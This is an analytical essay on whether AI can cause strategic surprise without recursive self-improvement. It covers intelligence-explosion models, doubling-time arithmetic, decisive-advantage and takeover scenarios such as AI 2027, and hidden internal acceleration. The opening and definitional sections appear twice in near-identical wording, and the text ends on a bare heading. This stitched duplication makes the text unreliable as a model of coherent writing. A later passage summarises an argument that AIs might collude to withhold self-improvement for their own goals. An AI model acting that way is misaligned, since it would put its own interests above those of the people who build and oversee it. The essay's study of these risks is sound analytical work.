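# Is recursive self-improvement necessary for strategic surprise from AI?

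## What the question asks and how a case can answer it

Strategic surprise is an unexpected development that invalidates core planning assumptions of decision makers and forces a major response. Most research on it concerns war, with the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as the standard examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer possible source, and many people who worry about it have recursive self-improvement in mind, a loop in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, which design better ones in turn. They imagine the loop running so fast that its owner holds enormous capabilities before outsiders notice. The question is whether strategic surprise from AI requires this loop, or whether AI that people build in the ordinary way could also cause such surprise.

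The answer matters to anyone deciding what to watch. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge policymakers to find out how far AI companies have automated their own research and development (R&D), partly to detect the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) call automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". They describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act outside them.

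If AI can cause strategic surprise only through recursive self-improvement, a government that monitors that process closely has all the warning it needs. Otherwise, the government could monitor it perfectly, see nothing alarming, and still find that AI has made its plans unworkable.

Recursive self-improvement is hard to monitor, even if strategic surprise depends on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes public measures of how much AI research is done by AI. But Toner and colleagues warn that such data may not settle the matter, because optimists and sceptics about recursive self-improvement can both explain away contrary evidence. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence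 that METR found most informative.

### What makes a surprise strategic

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution white paper (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), defines a strategic technological surprise as a development in or around a technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. This definition is precise enough to test cases against.

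For a surprise to be strategic, it must catch out a decision maker who shapes overall policy on the matter. An engineer or investor who failed to see something coming does not qualify. Decision makers can be surprised even when somebody else forecast the event correctly. They may be unprepared even after receiving a warning, because it came too early, seemed improbable, competed with a more immediate threat or did not suit their agenda.

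The disruption has to be deep enough to overturn the existing equilibrium in at least one domain. The response has to be large, with money moved, institutions rebuilt and policy reformed. Strategic surprise in the older military sense usually also involves a perpetrator who means to catch a rival off guard, but Langan Riekhof and Lin relax this for technology, where a disruption can occur without anyone intending it. In their example, Sputnik, Americans in 1957 thought a satellite was possible but did not expect the Soviet Union, which they considered backward, to launch one first. The US response included founding the Advanced Research Projects Agency the next year.

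Langan Riekhof and Lin sort these surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which they strike:

- Emergence is the rare case of a discovery that overturns accepted science. Cold fusion would have been one, had it worked.
- Timing is the early arrival of something people did expect, such as a quantum computer able to break current encryption within the next couple of years.
- Application is a new use for an existing tool. Hobby drones in Ukraine became artillery spotters and grenade droppers.
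- Diffusion is spread at a speed nobody planned for. Electric light took almost 70 years to reach most American households, while smartphones and language models spread far faster.
- Later effects include slow harms, like those of asbestos, and cascades in which several technologies combine, as the internet did with personal computers and smartphones.

This scheme does not refer to how a technology came about. Recursive self-improvement might produce a surprise of emergence or timing, but a surprise of application or diffusion needs only an existing system and people who use it in ways planners had not considered. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect the greatest risk to lie in unplanned uses and long-term effects, more than in a failure to forecast particular advances. Their judgement is about technology in general, so someone who thinks AI is different can accept the whole framework and still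 argue that, for AI, only recursive self-improvement moves fast enough to surprise governments. The definition therefore leaves the necessity claim open, and settling it requires facts about AI and about institutions.

Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that the definition has a weakness. If a surprise becomes strategic when it warrants a major response, then policymakers partly decide which surprises are strategic, and the label is "somewhat discretionary". A government can make a minor event count by panicking, or keep a major one from counting by being complacent. People on either side of an argument can then dismiss any awkward case as an overreaction or present any press scare as a major planning failure. The best safeguard I can see in the definition itself is to check separately whether policy really rested on an assumption that turned out to be false and whether a major response followed.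 If there was a response but no such assumption, the event was a scare rather than a strategic surprise.

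## What the question asks and how a case can answer it

Strategic surprise is an unexpected development that invalidates decision makers' core planning assumptions and forces a major response. Most research on it concerns war, and the standard examples are the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer possible source, and many people who worry about it have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, which design better ones in turn. They worry that this loop could run so fast that its owner would hold enormous capabilities before outsiders noticed. The question is whether strategic surprise from AI requires this loop, or whether AI that people build in the ordinary way could also cause such surprise.

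The answer matters to anyone deciding what to monitor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how far AI companies have automated their own research and development (R&D), partly to detect the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". It describes a scenario in which AI progress accelerates in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act outside them.

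If recursive self-improvement is the only way AI can cause strategic surprise, a government that monitors it closely has all the warning it can use. If there are other ways, that government could measure self-improvement perfectly, see nothing alarming, and still face a surprise that wrecks its plans.

Even if strategic surprise does require recursive self-improvement, watching for it is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes public figures for how much AI research AI itself performs. But Toner and colleagues warn that such data may not settle the matter, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. METR had unusual access for an outside evaluator when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October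 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What makes a surprise strategic

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a white paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, defines a strategic technological surprise as a development in or around a technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. This definition is precise enough to test cases against.

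Strategic surprise has to happen to a decision maker who shapes overall policy on the matter, not just to an engineer or an investor. It can happen even if somebody else forecast the event correctly. Decision makers who received a warning may still be unprepared because it came too early, seemed improbable, competed with a more immediate threat or did not suit their agenda.

The disruption must be deep in at least one domain and overturn its existing equilibrium. The response must be large, on the scale of new institutions, policy reform or a major shift of resources. Strategic surprise in the older military sense usually also requires a perpetrator who means to catch a rival off guard, but Langan Riekhof and Lin relax this for technology, where a disruption can occur without anyone intending it. Sputnik, one of their examples, has all these elements. In 1957 Americans thought a satellite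 was possible, but they did not expect the Soviet Union, which they considered backward, to launch the first one. The U.S. response included founding the Advanced Research Projects Agency the next year.

Langan Riekhof and Lin sort these surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which they strike:

- Emergence is the rare case of a discovery that overturns accepted science. Cold fusion would have been one, had it worked.
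- Timing is the arrival of something at a moment nobody anticipated, such as a quantum computer able to break current encryption within the next couple of years.
- Application is a new use for an existing tool. Hobby drones in Ukraine became artillery spotters and grenade droppers.
- Diffusion is spread at a speed nobody planned for. Electric light took almost 70 years to reach most American households, while smartphones and language models spread far faster.
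- Later effects include slow harms, like those of asbestos, and cascades in which several technologies combine, as the internet did with personal computers and smartphones.

The categories in this scheme do not depend on how a technology came about. Recursive self-improvement might produce a surprise of emergence or timing, but a surprise of application or diffusion needs only an existing system and people who use it in ways planners had not considered. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect the greatest risk to come from unplanned uses and long-term effects, more than from a failure to forecast particular advances. That is a judgement about technology in general, so someone who thinks AI is different can accept the framework and still argue that, for AI, only recursive self-improvement is fast enough to surprise governments. Whether it is necessary therefore depends on facts about AI and about institutions.

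Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that the definition makes the label "somewhat discretionary". If a surprise becomes strategic when it warrants a major response, then policymakers partly decide which surprises are strategic. A panicky government can apply the label to a minor event, and a complacent one can fail to apply it to a major event. This makes it easy to dismiss an awkward case as an overreaction, or to present a press scare as a collapse of policy. It helps to check separately whether policy rested on an assumption that turned out false and whether a major response followed, because a response without a false assumption behind it is only a scare.

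### Three degrees of surprise

People use the word "surprise" for events of very different weight, and the loop may be necessary for some and not for others.

The mildest kind of surprise is a result that specialists did not expect but that changes no government's plans. The discovery of prions in 1982 began this way. It challenged the view that an infectious agent must carry DNA or RNA, and only later forced changes in food and blood safety. A strategic surprise, in the Hoover sense, is more consequential, but it does not always start by surprising experts. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shocked American policymakers in 2025 but, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, did not shock most AI researchers.

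The most extreme outcome is a decisive advantage for one actor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as an advantage that the leader can maintain and consolidate indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats a "strategic monopoly" on power as more than a breakthrough that catches rivals off guard. The bar is very high because, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a superintelligent system would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

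Recursive self-improvement is most plausibly necessary when the surprise is a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might dominate rivals who have today's systems yet give no decisive advantage over rivals only slightly behind. A decisive advantage would therefore require a wide lead, and a feedback loop is the obvious way to gain one quickly. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But nobody has obtained a decisive advantage through AI, so no past case can confirm or refute these claims.

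Recursive self-improvement looks much less essential for an ordinary strategic surprise. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that AI already threatens assumptions beneath American defence plans, and their argument does not rest on self-improvement. They imagine an analyst working around 2010 or 2015. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest problems in a recurring protein-structure competition rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, it would not have reached the level of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, until the 2070s. Weapons programmes run for decades. The Columbia-class submarine, for example, is due to serve until late this century.

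The extrapolation slightly favours Generous and colleagues' case, because later progress can easily exceed a straight line drawn through a slow period. AlphaFold surprised biologists but did not overturn a defence plan. Generous and colleagues also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough with the potential to undermine American military superiority. They make strategic surprise without recursive self-improvement plausible, but they don't give an example of it.

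### The loop, strong and weak

In its strong sense, recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little human direction. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would follow. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use a sense at least as strong, in which the system develops its successor "fully autonomously". They write that "we are not there yet".

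The weaker loop is AI-assisted research, in which AI speeds up the human researchers who build the next system. This is already routine at the leading companies.

Many writers call both of these recursive self-improvement. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected definitions from Good onward. They include Clark's distinction between a "maximalist" version, where AI designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, where the productivity of AI companies compounds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "very inclusively", even for cases where humans still do almost all the work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for any process in which AI helps with its own research and the improved AI then helps more. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the related word "self-improvement" applied even to a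 model that revises its own answer.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the widest definitions of the term would cover almost any technology in human history. They also separate automation from acceleration: AI could do all the research and progress might still slow if new ideas became harder to find. They roughly estimate that the self-improvement loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

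The answer depends on which definition of recursive self-improvement is used. In the strong sense, any strategic surprise that AI has already caused counts against necessity, because the full loop did not yet exist. In Ord's sense, the claim that recursive self-improvement is necessary is almost impossible to refute for recent years, since some AI tool helped to build nearly every recent model. But the claim is also uninteresting in that sense, because a coding assistant is a background condition, like electricity, unless its help was decisive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, and notes that more AI participation does not by itself show that this is happening.

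### Scaling and benchmarks

The main alternative to the loop is scaling: improving a model by training it with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A language model first learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Larger training runs generally lower the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after this first stage. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

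Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, to measure what a finished model can do. In one of them, SWE-bench, the model is given real software and a real bug report and has to fix the bug. Scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, so the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. To get around this problem, the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale so that a sudden acceleration becomes visible. The index can't show what caused a rise, because a bigger training run, a clever new method and a team of AI researchers could all produce the same curve.

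### What a case can settle

If recursive self-improvement is necessary for strategic surprise from AI, then no such surprise can happen without it. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, but it can't be proved by collecting cases in which recursive self-improvement was present. In a clear counterexample, an AI development broke an assumption that decision makers had relied on in their planning, a major response followed, and recursive self-improvement did not drive the development.

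Such a refutation would leave other claims about the loop open. The loop could still be the fastest or most dangerous route to surprise. Someone who believes in necessity could also fall back on the claim that only the loop gives a decisive advantage, which a lesser surprise would not disprove, or that the loop lies behind *most* strategic surprises from AI. That last claim is about frequency, and it can't be tested with famous episodes, because people remember them for being surprising. Developments that governments foresaw and absorbed leave no episode to study, so a collection of surprises can't show how often surprise occurs.

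Cases from before AI are even weaker evidence. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 show that well-funded institutions can be unprepared for a rival who moves at human speed. They don't show that AI will surprise anyone, but they weaken the necessity argument's premise that competent watchers will notice anything slower than an intelligence explosion. Langan Riekhof and Lin list several conditions behind past surprises: deception by the other side, a belief that the event could not happen, attention fixed on current events, and barriers between organisations that each held part of the picture. All of these can be present when events move slowly.

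Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. Who expected what? The best evidence predates the event, and experts and decision makers need separate answers.
2. What happened? This includes the assumption that failed and the response, if there was one.
3. What caused it? Scaling, a new training method, secrecy and an institution's blind spot are all candidates, and more than one may apply.
4. What part did AI-driven research play? It may have played none, or sped up human researchers, or run as a full loop. Where it played some part, the test is whether the surprise would have come without it. Outsiders depend heavily on the companies for this evidence, so the honest answer will sometimes be "no part that anyone has disclosed".

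## The argument that only self-improvement could surprise us

People who think that strategic surprise from AI requires recursive self-improvement seldom spell out their reasoning. It goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary AI progress is smooth and public, so institutions can follow it and adjust their plans in time.
2. A loop in which AI builds better AI would be fast enough and hidden enough to outrun them.
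3. Nothing else in AI would be.
4. So AI can cause strategic surprise only through the loop.

Most writing about intelligence explosions defends the second premise. Even if that premise is correct, the conclusion could be false, because the claim that nothing else could surprise us depends on the first and third premises. Whether those two hold depends on institutions as well as technology. A development surprises an institution when the warning time (from the first visible sign to the strategic effect) is shorter than the response time (what the institution needs to notice the sign, believe it and act). Recursive self-improvement would shorten the warning time, but a slow or sceptical institution can be surprised even by a development that gave years of notice.

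### From Good to *AI 2027*

I. J. Good wrote about an "explosion" in 1959, six years before his better-known paper. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind quote the passage in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Good expected the world to pass very quickly from having no really capable machine to having plenty of them. Part of his reason didn't depend on self-improvement. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came close to some critical size. In the 1965 paper he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that certainty, since ideas may get harder to find or self-improvement may run short of something that AI can't supply.

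The modern version took shape in 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to rewrite itself would differ from every earlier source of growth, because each improvement would make it better at improving itself. He thought one project might go from unremarkable to overwhelming in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that capability comes mostly from many small innovations, which firms buy, copy and combine, so growth would speed up across the whole economy. He expected machine minds to make the economy double in months or less, but he doubted that one small team could leave everybody else behind.

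Yudkowsky, too, considered causes other than recursion. As Shah and colleagues recount, he named five factors that could make progress abrupt: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns. In a cascade, one development sets off the next. An insight is a single idea that makes many problems easier at once. Neither requires an AI to do the research, so Yudkowsky, the loop's best-known advocate, was not committed to the third premise.

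The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most systematic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined the speed of improvement as the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each gain adds to the effort and skill available for the next. If resistance stays low, the AI could go from human level to far beyond it in days or less, and the first project to get there could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. But Bostrom also described another kind of jump, in which a single missing idea might hold AI back for years while everything else matures. When somebody finds that idea, the system could go from below human level to above it with no visible steps in between.

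By 2025 the argument had reached defence policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. In its example, an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies speed up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. But the paper raises strategic surprise when discussing superweapons, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. It presents these as an expected result of advanced AI in general and does not make recursion a condition.

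The most detailed account of the loop is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In it, a company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, keeps its best systems in house and uses them for AI research. Algorithmic progress runs at about one and a half times its normal pace in early 2026 and about fifty times by September 2027, while the public sees only weaker models. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, seems to have since returned to the original date. Its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027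 After All".

A company might be able to hide a self-improvement loop, but it could also keep a much stronger system trained by ordinary scaling inside for months. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so "substantial automation could occur without external visibility", and this applies to any new model. The loop might also be visible to some outsiders. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's agents early in 2027, well before the fastest phase, so at least one rival government knows a good deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other by detecting and sabotaging dangerous AI projects, which could not work against a loop that nobody can see.

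### How fast the loop could run

The claim about speed is more distinctive, and a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. "Software quality" is how much useful work the software gets out of those chips, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Suppose also that each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the effort ever spent) yields r doublings of software quality. A high r means that good ideas stay easy to find.

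To double quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each new doubling therefore costs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did. But the researchers now get through twice as much work per month. Dividing the first factor by the second, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go as follows:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Total, in months |
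|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.3 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 39.6 |

The process accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in such infinities. The model must stop describing reality before it reaches one.

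The early doublings matter more to anyone trying to get a warning. The first two take 10.2 months in the r = 2 case and 12 months in the r = 1 case, so an outsider with imperfect benchmarks would struggle to tell an explosion from steady growth at that stage. This supports the second premise, because much of the warning time has gone by the time the curves clearly separate.

The model also assumes that each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, people or AIs have to design, train and deploy the next system, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He shows that if this time has a floor, growth can still outrun any exponential but can't become infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. On the r = 2 row, a three-month floor would slow growth from the third doubling onwards, unless a single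 generation brought more than one doubling or the AI kept improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

### What researchers know about r

The value of r is uncertain, and most of the argument about explosions depends on it. Chan and colleagues use estimates from three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate. They calculate that after full automation, if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's in about a year and a half. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

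Chan and colleagues use two exponents, one for how much extra researchers speed up progress and another for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is the first divided by the second. The exponents average 1.40 and 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The simple model fixes the first exponent at 1. With the same r, each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. An exponent of 1.40 is also strange, because it implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, while Chan and colleagues warn that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. Ord follows the standard economic model and caps this exponent at 1. If the cap is right, an explosion remains possible, but the estimate of a year and a half looks less reliable.

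The estimates are imprecise. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from better chips, which would make r lower than estimated. However, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them could raise r. Shah and colleagues report an earlier study that found r = 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data. That study's median estimates for four other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

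Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the self-improvement loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%. They base it on the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and on a survey in which Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude sped up their work about fourfold. (Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four.) They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would make 9% too high as well. They also expect the figure to rise as models improve, and METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

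AI research also depends on chips, because it consists largely of experiments that use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but they may be able to judge other ideas only at full scale.

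AI's help may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress. A program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. They also think that an acceleration might be limited for a while to work that a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics. That could still matter a great deal to a government, though it would fall far short of producing a machine that outperforms everyone at everything.

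News coverage of Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper focused on time. In *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that a rapid scale-up would leave governments little chance to prepare or respond, and included the caveat that such an explosion is far from certain. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. A fast loop is possible, perhaps soon, and would be very hard to keep up with, which is nearly all the second premise requires.

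### Is ordinary progress smooth?

The first premise has had less scrutiny. Its most careful defence is probably the "approximate continuity" assumption that Shah and colleagues adopted at Google DeepMind in April 2025. They assume that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, research effort and data increase, without large jumps. They support this with four claims:

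- Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve.
- Ordinary scaling tends not to produce sudden, large jumps in general capability, as broad benchmarks measure it.
- Unpredictable gains on narrow tasks do occur, but fairly seldom, and performance almost never goes from chance level to above 90% in one step of scaling.
- The specific arguments for expecting jumps in future AI do not seem likely to hold.

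The first claim rests on the idea that a big research field splits into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one adds only a little to overall progress while the unsolved ones still limit it. For the second claim, Shah and colleagues cite studies that predicted the scores of larger models from smaller ones. One extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 percentage points on broad benchmarks. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, from models that used a twentieth of the computing power. The third claim is part of a long dispute over whether abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how researchers score them.

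Even if all four claims are true, they support the necessity argument less than one might expect, because the assumption deliberately relates capability to inputs, not to calendar time. Shah and colleagues think that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, there is a significant chance of a large jump in capability relative to calendar time, since research effort would itself surge. This supports the necessity argument, but inputs can also surge for other reasons, such as a company buying far more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a purely economic feedback that can accelerate without any AI doing research, in which better models earn more money, the money buys more computing power, and the computing power yields better models.

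Steady progress can also be fast. Chan and colleagues cite METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024, a rate that multiplies it by sixteen in a year. An official who knew the trend could have extrapolated it, but one who last looked at AI during the previous budget cycle would be badly out of date.

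Shah and colleagues accept sudden improvements so long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. That is a sensible standard for a safety team inside an AI company, which can test its models and add protections. Governments can tolerate less, because a plan can depend on one narrow ability. If a model suddenly became very good at finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid, governments would still have reason to worry even if its average score across 17 other tasks had stayed on trend.

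For evidence about other technologies, Shah and colleagues cite a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. Grace's team collected suspected cases of sudden progress, found historical data for each, and calculated how many years each jump would have taken at the earlier rate. By 2020 they had looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that each advanced at least one measure by more than a century's worth of progress in a single jump. Among them were the first nuclear weapons, the George Washington Bridge and a superconductor that physicists discovered in 1987.

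The team went looking for jumps, so ten events in 37 trends overstates how common they are. Grace concluded that a jump in AI was fairly unlikely and that the arguments for treating AI as an exception were not compelling, which supports the first premise. But the survey weakens the third premise, because none of the ten events came from a technology that redesigned itself. Most of them had no strategic importance, but the atomic bomb did, and a claim that surprise *requires* a self-improvement loop has to exclude rare cases as well as common ones.

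### Jumps that need no loop

An overhang, meaning unused potential that a single change can release at once, is one way to get a jump in AI without self-improvement. Computing power is the obvious example. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) every day. They allow roughly 500,000 tokens for a day of one researcher's work, which comes to the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If so, the chips for an enormous workforce are already in place, and only a good enough model is missing.

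Accounts of an intelligence explosion usually begin with that workforce. But its owner could just as well use it to break into computer networks or design weapons, which would give a rival good reason to worry before the AI had improved itself at all.

Models can also have abilities that no one has yet learned to use. Researchers found that language models past a certain size solve problems better if a user tells them to write out their reasoning step by step, a method called chain of thought. Shah and colleagues worry that someone outside the AI companies could discover a similar technique that works with ordinary customer access. Users everywhere would suddenly gain abilities that no one had tested for safety, which they call "potentially destabilizing". This would involve no new model or training run for a government to monitor.

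With thresholds, by contrast, the model itself may improve only slightly. Suppose a cyberattack needs twenty steps in a row to succeed. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of nine percentage points, even though the attacker would now usually succeed instead of usually failing.

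Shah and colleagues find thresholds the most convincing argument for future jumps, but they expect the impact to be minimal because other technologies also have thresholds and large jumps are still rare. This is reasonable as a forecast of benchmark scores but weaker as a forecast of strategic effects, which depend on what people can finally do with a system. A government could get some warning by testing complete attacks instead of single steps, though it would have to guess which attacks to test.

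The remaining route to surprise is a single new insight. Both *Superintelligence Strategy* and Shah and colleagues retell the story of Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Within days, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But the bomb took another twelve years and a vast industrial effort. Someone who thinks surprise requires the loop can therefore fairly answer that insights normally take a long time to turn into working technology, and that other people may notice in the meantime.

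There may be less time to notice an advance in AI, because a new training method is mostly software and a company that already owns the chips can try it straight away. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different method could start well above the existing trend, even if it improved smoothly from there, but they consider this unlikely.

### Gradual progress and decisive advantage

Some people who reject sudden jumps in AI progress also reject them for recursive self-improvement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable task, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already changing the world. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent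 at it.

If Christiano is right, the loop would give visible signs before it became overwhelming, and the second premise is much weaker. Even so, his "slow" takeoff is extremely fast by government standards. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The world economy has never grown that fast in recorded history. Defense ministries plan submarines decades ahead, so four years might leave them little time to respond. Whether a gradual takeoff surprises anyone therefore depends heavily on how quickly they can respond.

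By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. When technology advances faster, a lead of the same length in time means a larger lead in technology. In the simple model above, a six-month lead is worth one doubling when doublings take six months and two when they take three. A leader that kept its own discoveries secret while learning from everybody else's might end up far ahead without any single month looking dramatic.

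This is a good reason to distinguish "sudden" from "decisive", but a weaker reason to think that recursive self-improvement is unnecessary. A steady lead becomes more valuable only because progress is accelerating, and AI that helps with research is a likely cause of that acceleration. The lead also has to last, but spies, published papers and employees who change jobs all help rivals catch up. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is at most nine months ahead at the start.

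### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

Most accounts of the loop assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since a more capable system can pursue almost any goal more effectively. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. His example is an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. If this AI builds a stronger one and gives it a copy of that goal, the new AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. The first AI must then compete for the world's metal with a system that is better at making clips.

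An AI might improve itself if it gained the ability before it understood the danger, or if it had already solved alignment, the problem of making a new system share its maker's goals. Salib thinks AI will more likely recognise the danger while alignment is still unsolved. He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to hold back, perhaps more easily than competing companies or countries can. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

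That condition is hard to meet. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them because people assign them the work, and the companies do not need the systems' agreement to train a successor. Salib's argument applies to AI that has its own goals and enough freedom to act on them, so it gives little reason to expect today's research agents to refuse the work.

If he were right, though, the necessity argument would imply that strategic surprise from AI is less likely than people fear. Salib isn't reassured. He writes that humans "might create dangerous superintelligent AIs without any help from AIs themselves", and that much weaker systems could hack, deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. He wants regulators to pay more attention to those dangers if the self-improvement loop turns out to be unlikely.

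## The Soviet atomic bomb, August 1949

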